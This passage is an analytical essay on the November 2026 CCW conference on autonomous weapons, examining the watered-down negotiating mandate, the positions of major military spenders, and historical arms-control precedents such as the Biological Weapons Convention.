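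The United States reportedly wanted five years of work towards a non-binding text. Russia preferred discussions with no fixed end. When Løvold asked about Schialer's plan, a State Department spokesman declined to comment on ongoing negotiations, and Russia's mission in Geneva did not reply. Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, began consulting delegations privately on 28 October, the day before the General Assembly's First Committee voted for negotiations.

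The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told governments to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or did not specify an outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW. Neither a rejected mandate nor weaker confidence in the CCW was likely to worry a government that did not want the CCW to produce a treaty.

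### Russia's objection to observers

The conference nearly failed over a separate dispute about observer organisations' right to speak. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that Russia had stalled two smaller CCW meetings the week before, one on mines and one on unexploded munitions. Russia would not approve their agendas unless they restricted when observers could speak, and both meetings ended without an agreed agenda.

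Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. The main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

Ireland, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, called this a prospective veto over what observers could say. Germany objected that it would take powers away from the president of the meeting. The United Kingdom said that moving observers to the end of the day implied they had nothing to add. The United States, which agreed with Russia about the draft text, also opposed the Russian conditions on how the meetings should run.

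On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda as well. This took time from a five-day meeting, and any delay suited a government that did not want negotiations. But Russia had raised the same objection at meetings on mines, where no mandate on autonomous weapons was at stake. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Russia was angry at the EU, but only weak evidence of its views on AI.

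### The night of 20 to 21 November

Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. His account of what followed is the most detailed, but he writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The Associated Press confirms the outcome and the verb "elaborate", but does not describe the steps in between.

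| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol" |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" |
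| Later still | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Dropping the word "protocol" was the most serious change legally, because a CCW protocol is binding and an "instrument" need not be. Supporters of a treaty first tried to keep a presumption that the result would be a protocol, then gave that up too.

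The word "elaborate" in the CCW's new mandate is less of a defeat than it looks. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that convention five years later. But the 2019 mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW's new mandate names no legal form. The change of verb would have mattered little if the CCW's mandate had kept the word "protocol".

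The last words to be removed were "prohibitions and restrictions", which described the two tiers. Without them, an instrument could consist entirely of advice on training and testing. Russia reportedly objected to the phrase, although the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates had also argued about whether the instrument should add new rules. Under one version, it would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

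The text Russia refused at two in the morning no longer committed anyone to a treaty, and its consensus rule would have let Russia block whatever the negotiations produced. Its objection must therefore have gone beyond the fear of being bound. Russia may have objected because opening negotiations on prohibitions would make it harder to argue later that existing law is enough.

The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Schialer's draft, which proposed negotiations, had been public for four weeks, so if the delegation had no such instructions, Moscow had probably decided not to give them.

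### What the conference adopted

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. JURIST, which links to the draft final document, reports that the parties put off deciding the instrument's legal form. When it finishes drafting, the group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties would then have to agree on that recommendation, again by consensus.

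The group is scheduled to meet for ten working days in 2027, the same number as in 2026, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Schialer had proposed 15 days for the year, and the seven states wanted 25. The group needed three years to agree on elements and will now try to write the whole instrument at the same pace.

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The best support for this view is that the new mandate calls for an instrument, while the old one called for "elements of an instrument". A proposal to keep the old verbs, "consider and formulate", failed. The United States also did not get five years or a decision that the text would be non-binding.

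The ICRC regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and Human Rights Watch found the outcome disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that the decision postponed the problem for two years. Løvold publishes with the same organisation, so her comment and his verdict should not count as two independent opinions.

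Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of both a "significant achievement" and a glass half full or half empty. The Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules had stalled, while The New Indian Express ran an Agence France-Presse report under the headline *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The critics' reading is stronger on the prospects for a treaty, because the parties did not settle any of the points that divided them. The Swiss reading describes the procedure fairly. By the end of 2028 there may be a complete text with a recommendation attached, and a government that still refuses would have to reject specific terms.

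### How many states support a treaty

Reports on the conference often cited 98 supportive states. The number comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally that Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the week. The coalition compiled it by monitoring governments' positions, and the conference never held a vote.

JURIST describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is looser than the coalition's headline suggests. A government open to negotiations may still want to see the terms first. The Brussels Times went further than the headline and wrote that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. Most proposals, however, combine bans with regulation.

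Ten weeks earlier, in September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Some of the 22 additional states in the later tally of 98 may have been won over since, but others may appear only because that tally includes states that are merely open to the idea, so the two totals do not measure how fast support grew. Even if all 98 were CCW parties, they would make up 77 per cent of the membership, and six of the 76 were not parties.

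In 2025, Article 36 had already called it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument. Any foreign ministry could make the same forecast, so the tally is weak evidence of who would ratify.

### What the bargaining revealed about particular states

France and the United Kingdom both voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2025. In Geneva, France called a particular draft ready for negotiation and the United Kingdom did not. France's statement is only moderately strong evidence that it would accept limits, since it could foresee a veto, but France did name a text that others can hold it to. The United Kingdom may have stayed silent because it had doubts about the wording, was cautious towards Washington or wanted to keep its options open.

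The American and Russian positions look identical in the voting record, but the talks also showed a difference between them. Both governments cut the September report, and both resisted a negotiating mandate in November. But in Løvold's account of the final hours, only Russia rejected the 2 a.m. text. The United States may have been ready to accept it, or may not have needed to speak because Russia was already objecting.

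凤凰网 reports that several of the clauses the United States had removed resembled requirements in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump ordered the department to update in June 2026. A government can follow a rule at home and still refuse to let other states hold it to that rule. The September session shows that the United States was unwilling to accept an international limit, but not how American forces would behave without one.

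CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel, along with the United States and Russia, as an arms producer whose opposition weakened the agreement. None of the detailed accounts attributes a specific objection to Israel.

Any of the seven sponsors, all supporters of a treaty, could have blocked the final text, as Russia had blocked the earlier ones. None did, although campaigners had urged governments to reject a mandate like this. The sponsors evidently preferred two more years of talks that include the large spenders to an open failure, even after losing all the wording they had sought.

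Accounts of the last night barely mention China and India, which together are responsible for about 15 per cent of the world's military spending. Either could have argued for the brackets around "protocol", supported the majority or said nothing. Their votes in New York do not show what they did, because a government can support negotiations in public and help to weaken the mandate in private. Drafts that identified the delegation behind each change would settle this, but the decisive bargaining took place off camera, and outsiders know about it mainly from what a few delegates chose to tell reporters.

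## What the largest spenders say and do about limits

The decisive bargaining of November 2026 took place in private, so the best evidence of each government's position is what it has argued over the years and the rules it sets for its own forces. In April 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating new law on autonomous weapons. China called for a ban the same week. France has since moved the furthest from its 2018 position, while Israel, Russia and the United States still oppose binding rules.

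### The United States

The United States would largely leave each state to control its own autonomous weapons in line with the law of war, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). US controls are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they reach the forces. Exceptions include supervised guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

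President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive points to a weakness in leaving control to each state. A president can loosen a national rule without asking any other government, and other governments have no right to complain if American forces ignore the rule.

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and judged moving too slowly a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning to strikes. Bot Mutiny, citing a report in The Intercept, notes that in September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

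The strategy also required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", which brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic allowed many military uses but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It excluded the weapons because it considered current models too unreliable, but did not rule them out permanently. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both exclusions. Officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carried out.

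After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and accepted a limit on autonomous weapons that depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require. If the Pentagon loosened its directive, that limit could loosen too.

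The argument that an elected government, not a company, should set military policy is reasonable, but it does not count against a treaty, which the president would negotiate and the Senate would have to approve. In both disputes, American officials refused to let an outsider forbid something that their own policy already restricted. This is good evidence that the administration wants to be free to change its mind, and weaker evidence that it plans to take people out of decisions to attack.

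Accounts of American conduct in Geneva vary. In September, diplomats cited both American and Russian opposition as a reason to doubt that the expert group would agree on anything, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that in November diplomats told the Guardian the Americans were looking for a path to consensus while Russia was filibustering. The November account makes it somewhat more likely that the United States could have accepted the text Russia rejected, though by then the text committed nobody to a treaty.

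### China's definition

In 2018 China called for a new CCW protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. Stop Killer Robots reported that when campaigners asked about the call, the Chinese delegation confirmed it but stressed that it covered only the use of these weapons. Under such a protocol China could still develop, build and stockpile them.

The ban would also cover very few weapons. In a 2018 working paper, China listed five features of the weapon it had in mind, and in a second paper in 2022 used the same five to describe an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. The table applies them to a hypothetical drone that searches a stretch of road and attacks any tank it finds. Its operator can call it back by radio.

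| Feature in China's papers | What it means | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough force to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills whatever the conditions and targets | No, if it can recognise tanks |
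| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

China presents the features as a set, so a weapon apparently needs all five to be unacceptable. The drone has only one, although it chooses its own targets and meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Even if its maker removed the radio, so that nobody could intervene or call it back, it would still lack two. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, since it could attack their own troops and nobody could switch it off. Existing law also forbids indiscriminate attacks, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting its own ban.

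The 2022 paper classes everything else as acceptable, including highly autonomous weapons, provided people can suspend them at any time and the weapons comply with humanitarian law. China says this distinction separates the real humanitarian danger from useful technology. Its conduct at home fits this broad category of acceptable weapons. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligent" warfare, and at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 the army showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. China has not published an approval procedure for autonomous weapons comparable to the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell which designs its officers would reject.

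China was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol at the November conference, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian. That would make it awkward for China to argue later that no protocol was needed. But the summary does not record which weapons China thought the protocol should cover, and a protocol based on the Chinese definition could leave every existing programme unrestricted.

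### Russia's case that existing law is enough

Russia has argued for years that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and needs no additions. In its 2024 working paper for the expert group, cited by Jurist, it added that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests by consensus. Russia also holds that each state should decide how its commanders keep control of a weapon.

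The argument is strong because humanitarian law regulates what an attack does, whatever technology carries it out. It applied to aircraft and guided missiles without a separate treaty for each, and a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market already breaks the law. A new treaty that banned only weapons that cannot comply with existing law would repeat that law, while a broader ban would take away weapons that a careful army could use lawfully.

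Supporters of a treaty reply that a general duty to take precautions gives engineers no specific limit to design to. Towns post speed limits even though drivers already have to drive safely, because drivers disagree about what is safe and the police need something to measure. Similarly, if a rule limited a drone's search to two hours, a lawyer could reject a design that broke it before anyone used the drone, whereas under the general duty people argue after an attack about whether the precautions were adequate.

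Existing law also has gaps that particularly affect the large spenders. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the first Additional Protocol, which contains the duty to review new weapons. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. But a government's argument that existing law is enough is weaker if it has not accepted this duty, which applies to weapons designers.

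Russia's conduct in November also does not quite fit its argument that the existing rules are sufficient and clear. Løvold reported that by Friday afternoon the draft proposed a protocol that would mainly "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law. If Russia believed its own argument, it should have had little reason to object, but its delegation still refused to negotiate. One explanation is that codifying the rules would settle what they mean, and Russia would lose the freedom to interpret them during the war in Ukraine. According to Bot Mutiny, the first Ukrainian report of an AI-guided Russian drone came in July 2026 and was about a strike on a propane tank in Zaporizhzhia.

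### Israel, and whether autonomy protects civilians

Israel opposes binding rules, as do the United States and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Israel has argued in the expert group that existing law is adequate and that autonomous functions can help an army obey it.

Israeli industry has sold autonomous weapons for decades. The Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar without an operator having chosen it. China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought it. In Gaza the Israeli army has used AI mainly to recommend targets. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person marked by one such system, Lavender. The army replied that its systems are only tools for analysts, who examine each target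 independently.

The United States set out the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in a 2018 working paper. A weapon can disarm itself if it finds no target. Sensors can warn a commander that civilians are nearby. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, where a frightened soldier might shoot. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* gives two other common arguments, faster reactions to threats and less danger for an army's own personnel. If these arguments are right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

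Some of these benefits, such as missiles that disarm themselves and software that marks hospitals on a map, do not require a weapon that chooses its own targets, and any version of the two-tier approach would allow them. The other benefits depend on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and hits the wrong target in one out of ten. If AI halves the error rate but makes strikes so easy that the army carries out 400, the number of wrong targets hit rises from 10 to 20.

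Such an increase is plausible. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 50 officers shared that work, each would have three minutes per decision.

The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed at least 175 people. Maven, an AI system run by the company Palantir, had contributed to the targeting. Bot Mutiny relays a finding from Just Security that Maven did not flag that the site had become a school, and that none of the people who reviewed the data noticed either. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied, because people were making the decisions. The case provides little evidence about how a fully autonomous weapon would perform, but it weakens any general claim that adding AI, or adding a human reviewer, makes strikes safe.

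### India and the argument about definitions

India has long argued in Geneva that a treaty is premature until governments agree on a definition of the weapons. A definition written too early could cover the automatic guns that navies have used safely for decades, or miss the weapons that will matter in ten years. Negotiators would then have to reopen the treaty, and any party could block that under a consensus rule.

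The Pentagon's experience is good evidence against this argument. Its directive has used a one-sentence definition since 2012, and officials have been able to decide which projects need review. The argument weakened further in September 2026, when the expert group, which includes India, adopted its own description. The dispute about weather stations and missile batteries showed that this description is unclear in borderline cases, but so are many terms in the law of war, including "military objective".

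India's practical reasons may be different. It fought Pakistan in May 2025, it faces a better-funded Chinese military, and it has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because, it says, the treaty divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. In 2024, its armed forces adopted a framework for testing whether military AI is trustworthy, but the framework is guidance that India can change at any time.

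### The United Kingdom, France and Germany in November 2026

Press accounts appear to disagree about the positions of the three largest European spenders. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, 50 states, including France and Germany but not the United Kingdom, called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. A month later, again in Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian listed all three among the countries that had resisted a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. The second report also mentioned European and NATO states that had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, so the apparent disagreement exists even within that article.

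The two accounts agree about the United Kingdom, which has argued that existing law is a sufficient basis for regulating these weapons. In May 2025 it helped lead a joint statement in New York that praised the CCW as the best place for progress. Article 36 believes the real purpose was to stop states from taking the subject elsewhere. Four months later, the UK did not sign the statement that called the CCW's draft ready for negotiation. Its defence ministry's 2022 AI policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the United States, the UK has a national rule but does not want an international one.

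France and Germany most likely supported negotiations without insisting on a binding result. The statement they signed in September 2025 called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating "an instrument", a word that leaves the legal form open. Automated Decision Research notes that some states that back negotiations on the draft have not explicitly supported a legal instrument.

The October appeal was probably similar. Bot Mutiny describes it alongside an Irish-led plan to draft a protocol within a year, and a protocol would be binding. But by Løvold's account, only about a dozen states at the conference supported the one-year deadline, so most of the 50 cannot have been committed to the whole plan. France and Germany may well have called for negotiations in October and then accepted non-binding wording in November, when Russia would agree to nothing stronger. A reporter could fairly describe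 the call for negotiations as support and the acceptance of weaker wording as resistance.

France has been more specific than Germany. It said in the autumn that the expert group's report was a sufficient basis for a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems and regulates systems with autonomous functions". A ban makes little sense in a voluntary text, so France may want binding law for completely autonomous weapons. But French policy defines these weapons narrowly. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee defined them as weapons that could change their own rules of operation without any assessment by commanders. It recommended that France renounce them but continue research on weapons with partial autonomy. A ban using that definition would prohibit little more than the Chinese one.

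Germany has meanwhile paid for thousands of strike drones for Ukraine, made by the German company Helsing. Their software can keep tracking a target when jamming cuts the radio link, and the company says that a person approves each attack. Such drones would probably remain lawful under the French proposal, which may be part of its appeal to governments that are rearming. France and Germany have shown fairly clearly that they are willing to negotiate, but there is much less evidence that they would accept a rule that constrained their own purchases.

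### South Korea, Japan and Turkey

Bot Mutiny's summary also lists South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. All three have security ties to the United States.

South Korea faces North Korea across a fortified border and has fewer young men to conscript each year. It has tested sentry guns that can detect and track intruders, and its officials have said that a soldier must approve any shot. South Korea would rather not be bound by the rules under discussion, but it works hard on their details. At the September session only South Korea, Russia and the United States spoke ten times or more, according to a count by Automated Decision Research that ended on the morning of the last day.

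Japan has told the UN that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines under which it will not proceed with research on AI-equipped weapons unless people can remain appropriately involved. If Japan means this, a treaty ban on such weapons would restrict it very little, so its reluctance to accept one probably has other causes. It relies on American forces for its defence, and a rule that bound Japan but not the United States could make it harder for the two to fight together.

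Unlike Japan, Turkey is a major exporter of drones, and a strict rule could damage that industry. In 2021 UN experts on Libya reported that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had been programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The experts did not establish that it had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer has said that an operator selects the targets.

### Cheating rivals and frozen advantages

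Military planners also object on grounds other than the law. If a software update can remove a drone's need for human approval, they argue, a rival could obey the treaty in peacetime and break it on the first day of a war. A state that had complied would then have neither the weapon nor practice in using it. The objection is sound for limits on development and possession, because outsiders can hardly check them.

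The fear that an enemy will cheat is a weaker objection to limits on use. An army that may build and test autonomous drones, but not send them into towns, has the weapon ready if the enemy cheats. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also gives states some protection against rivals that do not join. Under Article 7, when one side in a conflict has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound in their relations with each other. A state would not automatically owe the same restraint to an enemy that had refused the rule and did not apply it. States can also withdraw with a year's notice, but not during a war.

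Governments that are ahead and governments that are behind can both fear that a treaty would put them at a lasting disadvantage. The leader fears losing the benefit of its lead. The Associated Press reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to develop them. A follower fears that the leader will learn what it needs and then stop others from doing the same, which is roughly India's complaint about nuclear weapons. Countries with small populations have another reason to fear a treaty. Israel and South Korea hope that machines will make up for soldiers they lack, so a limit on machines would favour neighbours with larger armies.

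These fears can all be sincere, but a single rule cannot harm everyone's relative position at once. If a ban removes the leader's advantage, the follower gains. A ban on development could freeze a gap in knowledge, because the leader's engineers would keep what they had learned. A rule limiting where and for how long drones may operate would apply to both sides and let each keep improving its technology. The fear of a frozen balance is therefore a better argument against the strictest proposals than against most of what the expert group discussed. Russia and the United States resisted the milder rules too, so this fear cannot be their only reason.

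### Do large budgets predict refusal?

Ten of the states covered here can be ranked by SIPRI's figures for military spending in 2025. Which of them count as refusing limits depends on whether "refusal" means voting against the General Assembly's call for negotiations in October 2026 or resisting binding law in Geneva.

| State, by military spending | Voted against negotiations, October 2026 | Position on binding law |
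|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Opposed |
| China | No | Support or willingness, with a narrow definition |
| Russia | Yes | Opposed |
| Germany | No | Backed negotiations, legal form open |
| India | No | Has called a treaty premature |
| United Kingdom | No | Resisted |
| France | No | Backed negotiations, legal form open |
| Israel | Yes | Opposed |
| South Korea | No | Resisted |
| Turkey | No | Resisted |

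Three of the ten largest spenders voted against, compared with two of the other 183 UN members, North Korea and Belarus. Large spenders were therefore far more likely to vote no, although most did not. Within the ten, the amount a state spends explains little about its vote. The opponents rank first, third and eighth in spending, and three states picked at random from the ten would rank at least that high on average about one time in five.

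The link between large budgets and refusal is stronger if refusal means resisting binding law. Six of the ten largest spenders opposed or resisted such law in November, India had earlier called it premature, and France and Germany left the question open. By contrast, Automated Decision Research counts 130 states, about two thirds of UN members, that have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. A large budget predicts reluctance to be bound much better than it predicts an open vote against talks. But China and Germany spend more than most of the states that resisted.

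North Korea and Belarus show that a state can refuse without a large budget, but they are only two of 183 states. Both are military allies of Russia, which probably explains their votes better than any AI programme does. Alliances explain less on the Western side. Sixteen of NATO's 32 members are on Article 36's list of states that called the draft ready for negotiation in September 2025, so membership alone did not determine a state's position. Close military cooperation with the United States may still have influenced Britain, Japan and South Korea.

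War and expected advantage together explain the position of the three opponents among the large spenders better than either does alone. Russia is fighting in Ukraine, and Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting in Gaza and Iran. Each was fighting an enemy with a smaller military budget, and may have expected to gain more from AI weapons than it would lose to them. War alone does not explain opposition, because Ukraine and Iran both expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny, and Pakistan signed the 2025 statement four months after its conflict with India. With only three cases, however, it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

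Distrust of the UN explains part of the American position, including why the United States began in 2025 to vote against resolutions it had previously supported. But American opposition to a treaty predates the current hostility to the UN and may well outlast it. The United States rejected new law in 2018, under Trump's first administration, and objected to treaty negotiations in 2021, under President Biden.

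Finally, France, Germany and China could have supported negotiations because they expected Russia to block them. There is some evidence against this for France, which openly rejected negotiations in April 2018 when it could have left the objections to Russia and the United States. Its later support therefore probably reflects some change of view, even if Russia's veto made that change easier. China's record offers no similar way to test the explanation, because China first called for a ban in the same week that five states rejected negotiations, and it has never had to vote on a protocol that was likely to pass.

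## Earlier limits that the major military powers accepted or refused

No rule on autonomous weapons has come close enough to adoption to show how China, France or the United States would respond to it. Limits on older weapons provide that evidence, because governments signed or refused them and their conduct over the following decades showed what they had meant. The table covers eight proposals for leading military powers to limit a weapon they had or could build. The powers accepted the first five, while the last three failed or have never taken effect.

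| Limit | Who had the capability | What they gave up, or would have | What they kept | How others could check | What they had signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | United States, Soviet Union | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit; bases on the Moon | Long-range missiles, military satellites | Visits on the Moon, none in orbit | Both backed a similar UN resolution in 1963 |
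| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear powers | Helping others get the bomb | Their own arsenals | Inspections of states without the bomb | Washington and Moscow tabled identical drafts in 1967; France and China stayed out until 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | All biological weapons | Vaccines and defensive research | Complaints to the Security Council | The United States ended its programme in 1969; the Soviet Union only changed its negotiating position |
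| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Mainly the United States and Russia | All chemical weapons | Tear gas for police, protective research | Declarations and inspections | A two-way deal in 1990 to destroy most stocks |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | United States, China and others with laser programmes | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Range-finders, dazzlers, lasers against sensors | No inspections | The United States resisted until 1995, then adopted its own rule |
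| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Its atomic bombs, once controls worked | Its knowledge, and the bombs until then | An international agency running nuclear plants | Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first |
| Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Five nuclear powers, India, Pakistan, Israel | Nuclear test explosions | Arsenals and computer simulation | A worldwide network of sensors; inspections once in force | The five had stopped testing; India said it would refuse |
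| Protocol on checking biological weapons, 2001 | Many states with advanced biology | Secrecy at some laboratories | Defensive research | Declarations, visits, investigations | An American review had already turned against it |

In all five accepted cases, the leading powers kept the weapons they relied on most. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the most of them, but the United States and Russia could still rely on nuclear weapons. Together they had to destroy about 68,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States did not finish until 2023.

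The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over who should take the first risk. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed that an international agency own or control every dangerous nuclear plant, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners while its rival was still armed, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could look inside Soviet laboratories. The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect, and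 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament because the text had no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where India had no veto, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still cannot take effect without India's ratification. India's refusal was an accurate sign of its intentions, since it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States was the first to sign the treaty, and although its Senate rejected it in 1999, the country went decades without a test explosion. A state can therefore keep to a limit it has not ratified. The Soviet Union, by contrast, ratified the ban on biological weapons and kept developing them.

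### The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The United States had been developing biological weapons for a quarter of a century when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The country gave up fairly little, because germs work slowly, the wind can blow them back over the army that released them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also worried that a proven biological weapon would give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing.

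Britain suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, then dropped that demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature a year later. It forbids parties to develop, make or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban therefore depends on intent, since the same bacteria can be used for a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and won 2 of the Council's 15 votes.

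In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders secretly decided to expand their weapons programme. They put much of the work into Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government was suspicious but had no right to inspect, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United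 States, but these lapsed within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into the Russian military laboratories.

Before 1972, the United States had closed its biological weapons programme, which is the strongest kind of evidence that a state accepts a limit. The Soviet Union had only made speeches and dropped a negotiating demand, which a government planning to cheat could do as easily as an honest one. Few people in the West dwelt on this difference at the time, partly because they thought biological weapons so useless that cheating would hardly matter.

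The American signal did not convince its main audience, the Soviet Union, either. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command until he left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The theory of costly signals assumes that the other side can see the cost and believe it. Soviet officials could have read that American laboratories had closed and still supposed that the work had moved elsewhere.

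From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add the checks on compliance that the treaty lacked. By spring 2001 the chair had a draft of about 200 pages, under which states would declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July the Bush administration rejected it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The first objection was reasonable, because a laboratory can clean its equipment before inspectors arrive. But the United States offered no amendments, and that December it asked the parties to end the negotiations. Other governments also objected to parts of the draft. Iran, for example, wanted looser controls on biotechnology exports, which Western governments refused. Because the United States rejected the draft,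 nobody found out whether those governments would have signed it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) count the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful agreements, despite some violators. That judgement is fair on use, since armies have hardly ever attacked with biological weapons, but generous on development. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that even these bans failed to restrain rogue regimes and terrorists, but the worst violator of the biological ban was the Soviet Union, a superpower that had helped to write it.

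### How governments came to ban blinding lasers

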